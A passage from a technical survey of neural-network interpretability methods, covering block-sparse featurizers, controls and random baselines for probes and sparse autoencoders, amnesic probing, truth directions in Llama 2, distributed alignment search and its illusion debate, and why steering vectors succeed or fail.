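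The centres used both different concepts and a different method of intervention, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Moving an activation halfway to a centre also halves everything else the activation contains. This does little harm after "I think that", which has almost no content to preserve, but it could do more damage in the middle of a long answer.

### Sums of shapes

A mixture explains each activation mainly by one region, which becomes wasteful when properties combine freely. If a text can be in any of five languages, on any of ten topics, and either favourable or not, a region for each combination takes 100 regions. A method that adds a contribution from each property needs only three shapes. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, therefore model an activation as a sum of points, each from a different low-dimensional shape:

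$$x=\sum_{i\in S} m_i,\qquad m_i\in\mathcal M_i$$

where $\mathcal M_i$ is a shape, such as a circle or a line, and $S$ is the small set of shapes active on the input.

Block-sparse featurizers find the shapes by sorting an SAE's latents into blocks and keeping only the few blocks with the greatest length. If three blocks hold (3, −4), (1, 0) and (0, 2), their lengths are 5, 1 and 2, so a featurizer that keeps one block keeps both numbers in the first. An ordinary SAE would count each number separately toward its sparsity limit. The featurizers also allow negative values, because a circle around the origin includes points with negative coordinates.

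In a test on artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, the featurizers recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape's contribution. An ordinary SAE recovered about 53% because it broke the shapes into fragments, and the published mixture method also failed. However, Fel and colleagues generated this data from their own model of activations, so the test shows that the method works if that model is right.

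The interpretability company Goodfire, where much of this work took place, then applied the featurizers to DINOv3, an image model. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, reports on 32,000 concepts the method found there. Each block could use up to 16 dimensions, but most in effect used between two and four. In one block for arches, the position changes smoothly from the foot of the arch to its top. Using blocks in an image generator, the researchers could move through a range of pretzels with different knots.

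Part of this result could come from the method. Once a block is active, using another of its dimensions adds no further penalty, so training can lower the total penalty by putting several related one-dimensional features into the same block. Because reconstruction alone favours large blocks, Fel and colleagues also compared description lengths, the amount of information each method needs to specify the activations to a given accuracy. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions did. They still don't regard the count of dimensions as final, and it covers only images, which depict a three-dimensional world.

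They also returned to InceptionV1's curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves at different angles, which Cammarata and colleagues had described in 2020. SAEs later found latents for angles that no neuron covered. The featurizer put all the angles into one block, where the activations follow a continuous path as a curve rotates. Each neuron or latent responds to a particular angle along this path. Cammarata, now the main defender of single neurons, is one of the paper's authors.

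One pair of the block's coordinates behaves like $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, and another like $(\cos 2\theta,\sin 2\theta)$. Turning a curve by 180 degrees from $\theta=0$ moves the first pair from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) but returns the second pair to (1, 0). This explains the old puzzle of why some curve neurons respond twice in each full turn, since their activations depend on the second pair.

### Whether a circle is still linear

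Defenders of directions can reply that the circle of days fits Olah's wider sense of linearity, which allows a feature to have several dimensions. Any point on the circle is a sum $\cos\theta\,v_1+\sin\theta\,v_2$ of two fixed directions. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a small subspace, and object only to the claim that every feature has one dimension. Fel and colleagues' sum of shapes also fits Olah's wider sense.

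The wider claim that features lie in subspaces needs limits, because any set of activations lies in some subspace, even if that subspace is the whole space. The claim is informative only if each feature occupies a few dimensions, the features' contributions add up, and a vector's length represents the feature's strength. A feature whose meaning changes with its length would refute the claim, and the onion representation in Csordás and colleagues' small networks works this way. To refute the claim for current language models, someone would have to find such a code in a large transformer.

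The narrower claim, that features are one-dimensional, would fail if a model used a feature that cannot be split into one-dimensional parts. Its defenders can answer that seven directions describe the week and ten describe the character count. Gupta and colleagues' seven separate clusters make this answer more plausible for the week. But seven unrelated directions wouldn't explain why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that this order is the interesting part of the finding and that superposition does not explain it. The essay also warns that researchers may have found circles first because two dimensions are easy to plot. Gupta and colleagues point out that correlations in the training data can produce an order like that of the days, so the model may not use it in any computation.

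If the points between the known values have no meaning and no gradual effect, that is evidence against a continuous curve. Gupta and colleagues found this for the days of the week. Clusters are harder to refute because a mixture with enough small regions can approximate activations of almost any shape, so a close fit is not evidence for them. A fairer test would compare moving an activation to the cluster's centre with adding a direction for the same concept. If the direction worked as well at every starting point, the centre would be unnecessary. Comparing description lengths is also a fair test if every extra region or dimension adds to the length, because the result can favour either side.

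## The sceptical case: could the method create the pattern?

Mixtures may be able to fit almost any activations well, and a similar doubt applies to the methods behind the other accounts. Sceptics argue that probes, SAEs and the people or language models that describe latents could all find "concepts" in a network that has learned none, and several groups have now shown that they can.

### Fitting labels that mean nothing

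Suppose a researcher labels each input by tossing a coin. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often a flat boundary can separate such labels anyway. The theorem, which *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) restates, covers $m$ points in $n$ dimensions with no accidental alignments, and boundaries that pass through the origin. It implies that the probability is

$$P(m,n)=\frac{1}{2^{m-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{m-1}{k}$$

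This is also the chance that $m-1$ coin tosses give fewer than $n$ heads. In 100 dimensions, a boundary exists for every labelling of 100 examples, more than 99.99% of the labellings of 150, exactly half the labellings of 200, and fewer than one in a thousand of the labellings of 250. The limit is therefore about two examples per dimension, as the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains. Each activation in the 7B version of Llama 2 has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can perfectly fit labels assigned by coin toss to 4,096 examples and has an even chance of doing so for 8,192.

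Testing on new inputs exposes this kind of fit, because a probe trained on coin-toss labels gets only about half of the new ones right. The scores for latitude, longitude and the 1,036 story-based concepts all come from inputs the researchers had held back from training, so Cover's theorem doesn't explain them.

Searching through many candidates can also produce a false match. Suppose 32,768 latents respond at random to 100 examples, half of which contain a concept. A typical latent will match the labels on about 50 examples, but the best will match on about 70. On 100 new examples, that same latent will match only about 50, so researchers need one set of data to choose a latent and another to test it.

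### Control tasks and selectivity

Held-out data doesn't expose every shortcut. A probe trained to label parts of speech could identify the word "dog" from its activation and label it a noun because "dog" is usually a noun. It would also do well on new sentences, because most of their words appeared in the training sentences.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 parts of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. If "dog" drew "adverb", every "dog" became an adverb. No network could have learned these labels from ordinary text, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. They defined

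$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The table gives their results, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
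| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task, but it memorised far more. Even the linear probe got 71% of the random labels right, so choosing a linear probe doesn't rule out memorisation. Making the probes smaller greatly reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, didn't reliably help.

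Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which gives a probe more opportunity to memorise each word's part of speech. The higher accuracy may therefore not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

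Others objected to the design of the control. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointed out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task. The best strategy for the control is pure memorisation, which makes it a poor imitation of a real language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on the random labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

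Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A simple rule takes fewer bits than a long list of memorised cases, so researchers don't need to tune the probe's size first.

A control can rule out a shortcut only if the shortcut would work on the control too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, which left position as predictive as before. All 50 probes beat this control,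 by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) has a weaker control. Its probes predicted the final answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from the model's activations with 88% accuracy. A probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, so the paper concludes that the real probes were reading out information rather than computing the answer themselves. But a probe that computed the answer from the question would also fail if trained on random labels.

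### Networks that have learned nothing

Control tasks measure how much the probe contributes. Researchers can measure how much training contributes by running the same analysis on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe on the result identified 96.3% of parts of speech, almost as many as on ELMo itself, so training made little difference on this task. It made a clear difference on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, where the untrained network scored 79.9% and ELMo's two layers scored 89.7% and 84.5%.

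An untrained layer scores well because it rearranges its input without destroying it. If the input is a sum of two features, multiplying it by a matrix of random weights $W$ gives

$$W(x_1d_1+x_2d_2)=x_1(Wd_1)+x_2(Wd_2)$$

The directions change but the strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ don't, so a probe can usually still recover them. A nonlinear function complicates this but preserves much of the structure.

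Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this kind of baseline for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted words had activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and random versions.

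In one of the random copies, even the starting vectors for the tokens were random, but each token kept the same vector wherever it appeared. When the researchers drew a new vector for every occurrence of a token, the scores fell almost to chance. The SAEs evidently needed only a consistent vector for each token. One latent in a random network activated on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. The language model described it as marking people or organisations with authority over something.

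Trained and random networks did differ in how many tokens activated each latent. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$ in the texts that activate it most. A latent that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. In the random ones it stayed low. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

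SAEs can therefore find something in trained networks that they don't find in random ones. Heap and colleagues agree, but argue that the usual average scores don't reveal it. In some other cases, the scores do separate trained networks from random ones. The gap was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and *Towards Monosemanticity* found a clear difference in its one-layer transformer. SAEs were also much better at extracting meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones.

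*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. Latents whose directions had barely moved from random starting points scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary latents. On a test of editing facts, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The researchers also built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, some of which were far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The researchers criticise how the field evaluates SAEs but do not reject SAEs.

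### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The then-standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false positives when there is no real effect.

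Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that their own field has the same problem and some deeper ones. They gave 300 film reviews to a version of BERT, an early transformer, with random weights. Many directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a probe could partly predict this.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations but not the probe's success. For that, Méloux and colleagues compare the real network with $B$ random versions of it and compute

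$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

where $T$ is the probe's score on the real network, $T_b$ is its score on random version $b$, and $\#$ counts the versions that do at least as well. If 7 out of 100 random versions match the real network, $\hat p$ is 8/101, or 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. They ran the test on three well-known kinds of result, with 100 random versions each.

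- For sentiment in BERT, probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random versions. The later layers came closest.
- For parts of speech in BERT, only the middle layers were significantly better.
- For the latitude and longitude of places in Pythia 160M, the random versions kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything after them. These vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model was clearly better than this by its final layers.

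The right control depends on the claim. A random rotation, as in *Network Dissection*, suits a claim about neurons, but it is useless for a linear probe because it doesn't affect the probe's score. For probes that detect categories of words, such as animals, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) replaces each category with random tokens of similar frequency, length and type, to check whether the probe is detecting one of those properties instead.

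### Explanations as estimates

For Méloux and colleagues, random baselines are only a start. They want researchers to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated margin of uncertainty. An explanation $e$ has to answer questions about the network, such as what it would output if a certain neuron were zero. Its error is

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak C),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

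where $q(\mathfrak C)$ is the network's true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives, and $D$ measures the difference. The distribution $\mu$ sets how often each question comes up. For a probe, the questions ask for the labels of inputs, and the candidate explanations are all the linear readouts.

Often several explanations have equally low error. Suppose two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The network works just as well without B, so the explanation that the output depends only on A fits perfectly. So does the explanation that it depends only on B. To rule both out, a researcher has to run a further test, such as setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, but it would stay 0 if it depended only on B. The same experiment on B rules out the other explanation.

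When several explanations fit the evidence, Méloux and colleagues think researchers should report all of them. That would apply to the story-based vectors computed from only eight stories per side, because very different vectors classified well.

Méloux and colleagues argue that even someone who objects to this talk of estimates, because they believe a network runs one true algorithm, needs evidence that picks out that algorithm from the alternatives. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them. They also point out that the controls take little compute because they don't require retraining the network, and that 20 random versions are enough for $\hat p$ to fall below 0.05.

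### Which findings survive

If a layer does no better than an untrained network, it may still contain the information. Méloux and colleagues say this about parts of speech in BERT, where much of the information is already in the token vectors and passes through random layers intact. The trained network may also use this kind of information. For example, the word "awful" indicates a review's sentiment before the first layer processes it, and a network could well rely on that. The baseline shows only that the layers themselves may have added little.

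Some findings are hard to explain without training. Nothing in a network with random weights links the English word "sorry" to its Mandarin equivalent, yet the story-based vectors almost perfectly separate stories in a language missing from the data used to build them. Punctuation and numerals, which languages share, seem unlikely to account for this. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on text in several languages and on photographs, so it can't be a single-token latent like the one for "Stark".

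Scherbakov and colleagues' main tests of their vectors used new stories, real text and steering, but no untrained network. Within one language, an untrained network would probably score well, because word counts alone almost separate the two sides, and averaging activations over a story preserves much of the same information. Repeating the missing-language test on an untrained network would be more informative. For maps, only Pythia 160M has been compared with an untrained version, and the higher scores in Llama 2 still need that comparison. Until then, the best available baseline for the Llama 2 scores is Garg's predictor, which uses only the spelling of the names. To test Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, the same auditor could label neurons and rotated axes without knowing which were which.

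Untrained networks are little help in judging interventions. A network with random weights can't compute which day comes two days after Monday or predict where a line should break, so it has no correct behaviour for an intervention to change. The evidence that models use the circle of days and the curve of character counts comes from interventions that change such behaviour in a predicted way, so the baseline has to be other interventions on the same trained model.

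## Does the network use what can be read from it?

A probe can find a concept that plays no part in the network's output, because the probe's training doesn't involve that output. Later layers may never use the direction the probe found, or may no longer use it, as with the image positions in LLaVA-NeXT. The probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the concept. For example, if most of the French texts in a dataset are recipes, a probe for French may detect cooking. To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes. They can remove the direction, add to it, or replace its value with the value from another input. They can also use training to find which part of the activation to replace.

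### Removing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a network uses a property, erasing it should make the network worse at its task. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property and take its weight vector $w$.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along $w$:

$$h\;\longrightarrow\;h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

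3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat, until no probe beats the rule of always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point.
4. Run the rest of the network on what is left.

With $w=(1,0)$, the French text at (2.6, 0.4) becomes (0, 0.4). The repetition matters because a property often leaves traces along many directions.

Removing many directions harms a network's performance regardless of what those directions represent, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They tested each removal on the 768-number activations that BERT turns into words. Before any removal, BERT got 94% of the words right, because in this test it could see the word it had to output. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

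| Property | Probe | Most common label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
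| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Parts of speech clearly matter to the output. A probe also finds phrase boundaries far more often than guessing would, yet erasing them did no harm when the model could see the word it had to predict. When that word was hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing them lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than the random control, so the model may make some use of them. The evidence on grammatical relations is weak, because removing 738 of 768 directions ruins the model even when they are chosen at random. With the word hidden, accuracy was 4.67% whether the grammatical directions or random ones were removed.

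Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the property. This is partly because raw accuracy overstates how well some probes do. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy, but it is only 7 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label. If we rank the six properties by this margin instead, the correlation with the loss of word accuracy is about 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish a correlation, but the phrase boundaries show that a network doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can read accurately.

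### The truth direction

The best-known attempt to show that a language model uses a direction concerns truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, first located the relevant activations in Llama 2 by swapping them between inputs, which is called activation patching. They gave the model a prompt with two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then

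1. ran the model on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the activations;
2. ran the original prompt again, replacing the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one;
3. measured how far this moved the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", and repeated the swap for every token and layer.

Three groups of activations mattered: those at the name of the city, those at the end of the statement (especially its full stop), and those at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark guessed that the group at the end of the statement represented a judgement of the whole statement. But swapping the entire activation transfers everything that differs between Chicago and Toronto, so it can't isolate the effect of truth.

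For that, they computed directions from one set of statements and added them to the end-of-statement activations for another. The training statements were about cities or numbers, and the test statements were about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". They scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own measure, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. The effect is

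$$\frac{D^-_{*}-D^-}{D^+-D^-}$$

where $D$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". $D^+$ is its value for true statements, $D^-$ for false ones, and $D^-_{*}$ for false ones after the addition. If these are 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4 = 0.79. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as real true ones. Subtracting the direction from true statements gives the reverse effect.

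| Training text | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Trained probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Trained probe | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely words | Trained probe | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
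| | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their effects in the 13B model differed greatly. As with gender in the four-word vocabulary, the best vector for reading a concept can differ from the one that changes it. Suppose truth moves an activation from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and an unrelated feature adds varying amounts of (1, 1). The best probe direction is (1, −1), because the unrelated feature cancels out of the dot product. But truth changes the activation by (2, 0), which the difference in means recovers.

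The directions in the last two rows come from text that isn't true or false, only likely or unlikely, yet one of them still had an effect of 0.70. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements, so this test can hardly tell them apart. Probing helps to separate them on statements with "not", where true statements tend to be less likely. Probes for likelihood did worse than chance on such data, while truth probes trained on statements about cities, with and without "not", did well. Marks and Tegmark accept that their simple statements can't separate truth from, for example, what is commonly believed.

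A direction can evidently change a model's verdict on a statement without tracking truth in general. In the 70B model, a difference-in-means direction from plain city statements had effects of 0.58 and 0.89 on the verdict. But in Garg's 2026 test of that model, a probe trained on the same kind of statement did worse than guessing on sentences containing "not".

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model might need a truth direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so knowing whether the text has been accurate so far helps to predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer trained on data with this pattern memorised individual facts within a few steps, and much later began to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its prediction error. Experiments in pretrained language models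 were consistent with these results. The findings make it more plausible that models ordinarily use a truth direction, though the full mechanism is known only in the one-layer model.

### Learning what to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, combines swapping with a search for the right subspace. A common test sentence introduces Mary and John, mentions John again as the giver of some milk, and stops just before the receiver's name, which should be "Mary". The researcher

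1. writes down an algorithm that might solve the task, such as "note whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the other name";
2. takes two inputs, $A$ and $B$, and works out what the algorithm would output for $B$ if the noted position came from $A$;
3. rotates both activations with a matrix $Q$, so that $z=Qh$, replaces the first few entries of $z_B$ with those of $z_A$, and rotates back;
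4. adjusts $Q$ by gradient descent until the network's outputs match the algorithm's;
5. counts how often they match on new pairs, which is the interchange intervention accuracy.

If the subspace is a single direction $v$ of length 1, the swap is

$$h_B\;\longrightarrow\;h_B+\big(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B\big)\,v$$

Unlike a probe, which learns from labels, distributed alignment search (DAS) learns from the network's outputs, so it can't succeed with a direction that has no effect on them. What the subspace represents can still be unclear. The original DAS paper found a subspace that perfectly matched a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". Closer study showed that this subspace split into parts that recorded the identity of the words.

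### A dormant pathway

A swap can also succeed by making the network do something it doesn't normally do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It first computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and then outputs

$$y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3$$

The first value varies with the input but cannot affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third carries the number.

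Suppose $x$ is 1 and we patch from an input of 5. Swapping the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and the output 5, as it should. If we instead swap along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the third value doesn't change. The two inputs differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along $v$, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0). The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is again 4 + 1 = 5. This happens because the disconnected value differs between the inputs, and swapping along $v$ uses that difference to change the dormant value, which affects the output.

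Makelov and colleagues argue that MLP blocks are a likely place for this. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP block has 3,072 neurons but its output has only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the output. They used DAS to find two directions for the position of the repeated name, one in the neuron space of a single block and one in the residual stream. For each direction, they measured how much of the model's preference for the right name the swap removed. A score above 100% means the swap reversed the preference on average.

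| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

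Swapping one direction in the MLP block had a much larger effect than swapping the whole block. Removing the part of that direction that can't reach the output eliminated most of this effect, as the dormant-pathway explanation predicts. The residual stream direction kept its effect in the same test.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the swap in the MLP block changed only 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 answers over 90% correctly, and they would treat such a score as a failure to find anything. The model's preference for an answer can also halve without changing the answer, for example if its probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half still matters, because several components often contribute to the same task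 and three such shifts would change the answer.

The reply's main objection is that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction fail too. In the toy network, the right direction is the third value, and its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, but only because they leave the vector at its short length. Rescaling the vector to length 1, as the swap formula requires, gives 5 for both the right direction and the supposedly illusory one. The check therefore doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, which still supports the objection. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the toy network's hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles.

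The distinction is less arbitrary in GPT-2 because no rotation within the MLP block mixes it with the residual stream. Wu and colleagues also reproduced the main contrast, with an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. The two groups mostly disagree about what to call the weaker result. Comparing a subspace swap with a swap of the whole component can catch such cases with little effort.

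### Maps that match anything

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to separate the variables, which restricts it to linear subspaces. The onion code in small recurrent networks would defeat it, so one might allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm that solves the task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. Their proof assumes that

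- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations;
- every output can be reached from some activation at each layer;
- the network has enough neurons and layers to line up with the algorithm's steps.

If every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input. A flexible enough map can then compute the algorithm itself and output an activation that makes the later layers produce the required answer.

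In experiments that went further than the theorem, Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on the two-names task in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Even in models with random weights, the maps matched the algorithm with 100% accuracy. They also matched it to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. A linear map's score rose roughly as the model's ability did.

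An untrained network is therefore a useful baseline for interventions, but only when the intervention is trained. Testing on new data also helps, since the non-linear map failed on sentences with names that were missing from its training data. Large probes pose a similar problem because they can memorise labels, and neither problem has an agreed solution.

Using only linear maps avoids the problem but assumes part of what the test was meant to show. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. That makes the restriction reasonable for now, although researchers who search only with rotations are unlikely to find such a case.

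### Activations that never occur

No input to the toy network could produce (3, 2, 1), because the second value is always 0. Steering can also produce activations that no input could, especially when the push is as strong as it was for the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The later layers then receive activations that did not occur in training.

A steered model's behaviour can partly be a response to the disturbance itself, not only to the concept added. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added concept vectors such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At a moderate strength, it answered yes in 10.8% of these trials, and never when there was no injection. Removing the direction for refusing requests raised the detection rate to 63.8% and the false alarm rate to 7.3%. For 23% of a set of concept pairs, moving from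 the first concept towards the second and moving the opposite way both triggered detection, so the answers didn't depend only on which concept was added. The paper traced this to features that respond to disturbances along many directions.

### When steering fails

Even pushes of sensible size work for some concepts and fail for others. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test that needs no steering. It applies the model's unembeddings directly to the activations at layer $\ell$ and counts how often the correct next token $t_i$ comes first:

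$$A(\ell)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_v\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(i)}_\ell)\big)_v=t_i\Big]$$

The rows of $W_U$ are the unembeddings, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. For each of 24 concepts with two possible answers, Billa compared the highest value of $A$ at any layer with the largest rise in the target word's probability under steering. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Continents had a peak $A$ of 0.70 in one model, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77. Concepts involving odd and even numbers had peaks below 0.05, and steering had almost no effect.

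The layer also matters. In Gemma 2 2B, steering worked only in late layers. In the middle of the model, $A$ was zero, even though a small trained network could recover the answers for all five of Billa's broader tasks more than 70% of the time. This looks like a clear case of information that can be read but can't be controlled by simple steering. However, the small network might have worked out some answers itself, such as which day follows Wednesday.

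The correlation is also partly expected, because if the output layer already maps a direction to "Paris", adding more of that direction will make "Paris" more likely. Both quantities rise with depth, and controlling for depth lowered the correlation across layers in the five broader tasks to 0.51. Across those tasks, which differ in format, $A$ didn't significantly predict which concepts could be steered (0.18). $A$ also requires a one-token answer, so it is a poor guide to broad traits such as refusal, which Billa found can be steered from the middle layer.

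For such traits, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked at the examples used to build the vector. Each example $i$ gives a difference $\Delta_i$ between the activations with and without the behaviour, and the steering vector $v$ is their average. The examples' agreement is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\Delta_i,v)$$

The differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) average (2, 0), and their agreement is 0.89. The differences (1, 3) and (3, −3) have the same average but an agreement of 0.51. Across 36 datasets of behaviours and personality traits in a Llama 2 chat model, higher agreement and wider separation between the two groups of activations along $v$ each predicted more reliable steering. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well.

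Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, propose a different cause. They note that separation doesn't consistently predict success in other studies, and that a vector which works on average can still fail on a given input. They argue that each input has its own ideal change towards the concept, and that any steering vector used in practice also pushes the activation sideways. Suppose the ideal change is along (1, 0, 0). The vectors (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, −0.5, 0) both have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it, but one sideways push may help the concept while the other brings in concepts that suppress it. Researchers can estimate the size of the sideways push in advance but not which side helps, because the same difference between two activations can come from many mixtures of concepts. Gao and colleagues report finding the geometry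 they predicted for 100 concepts in several models.

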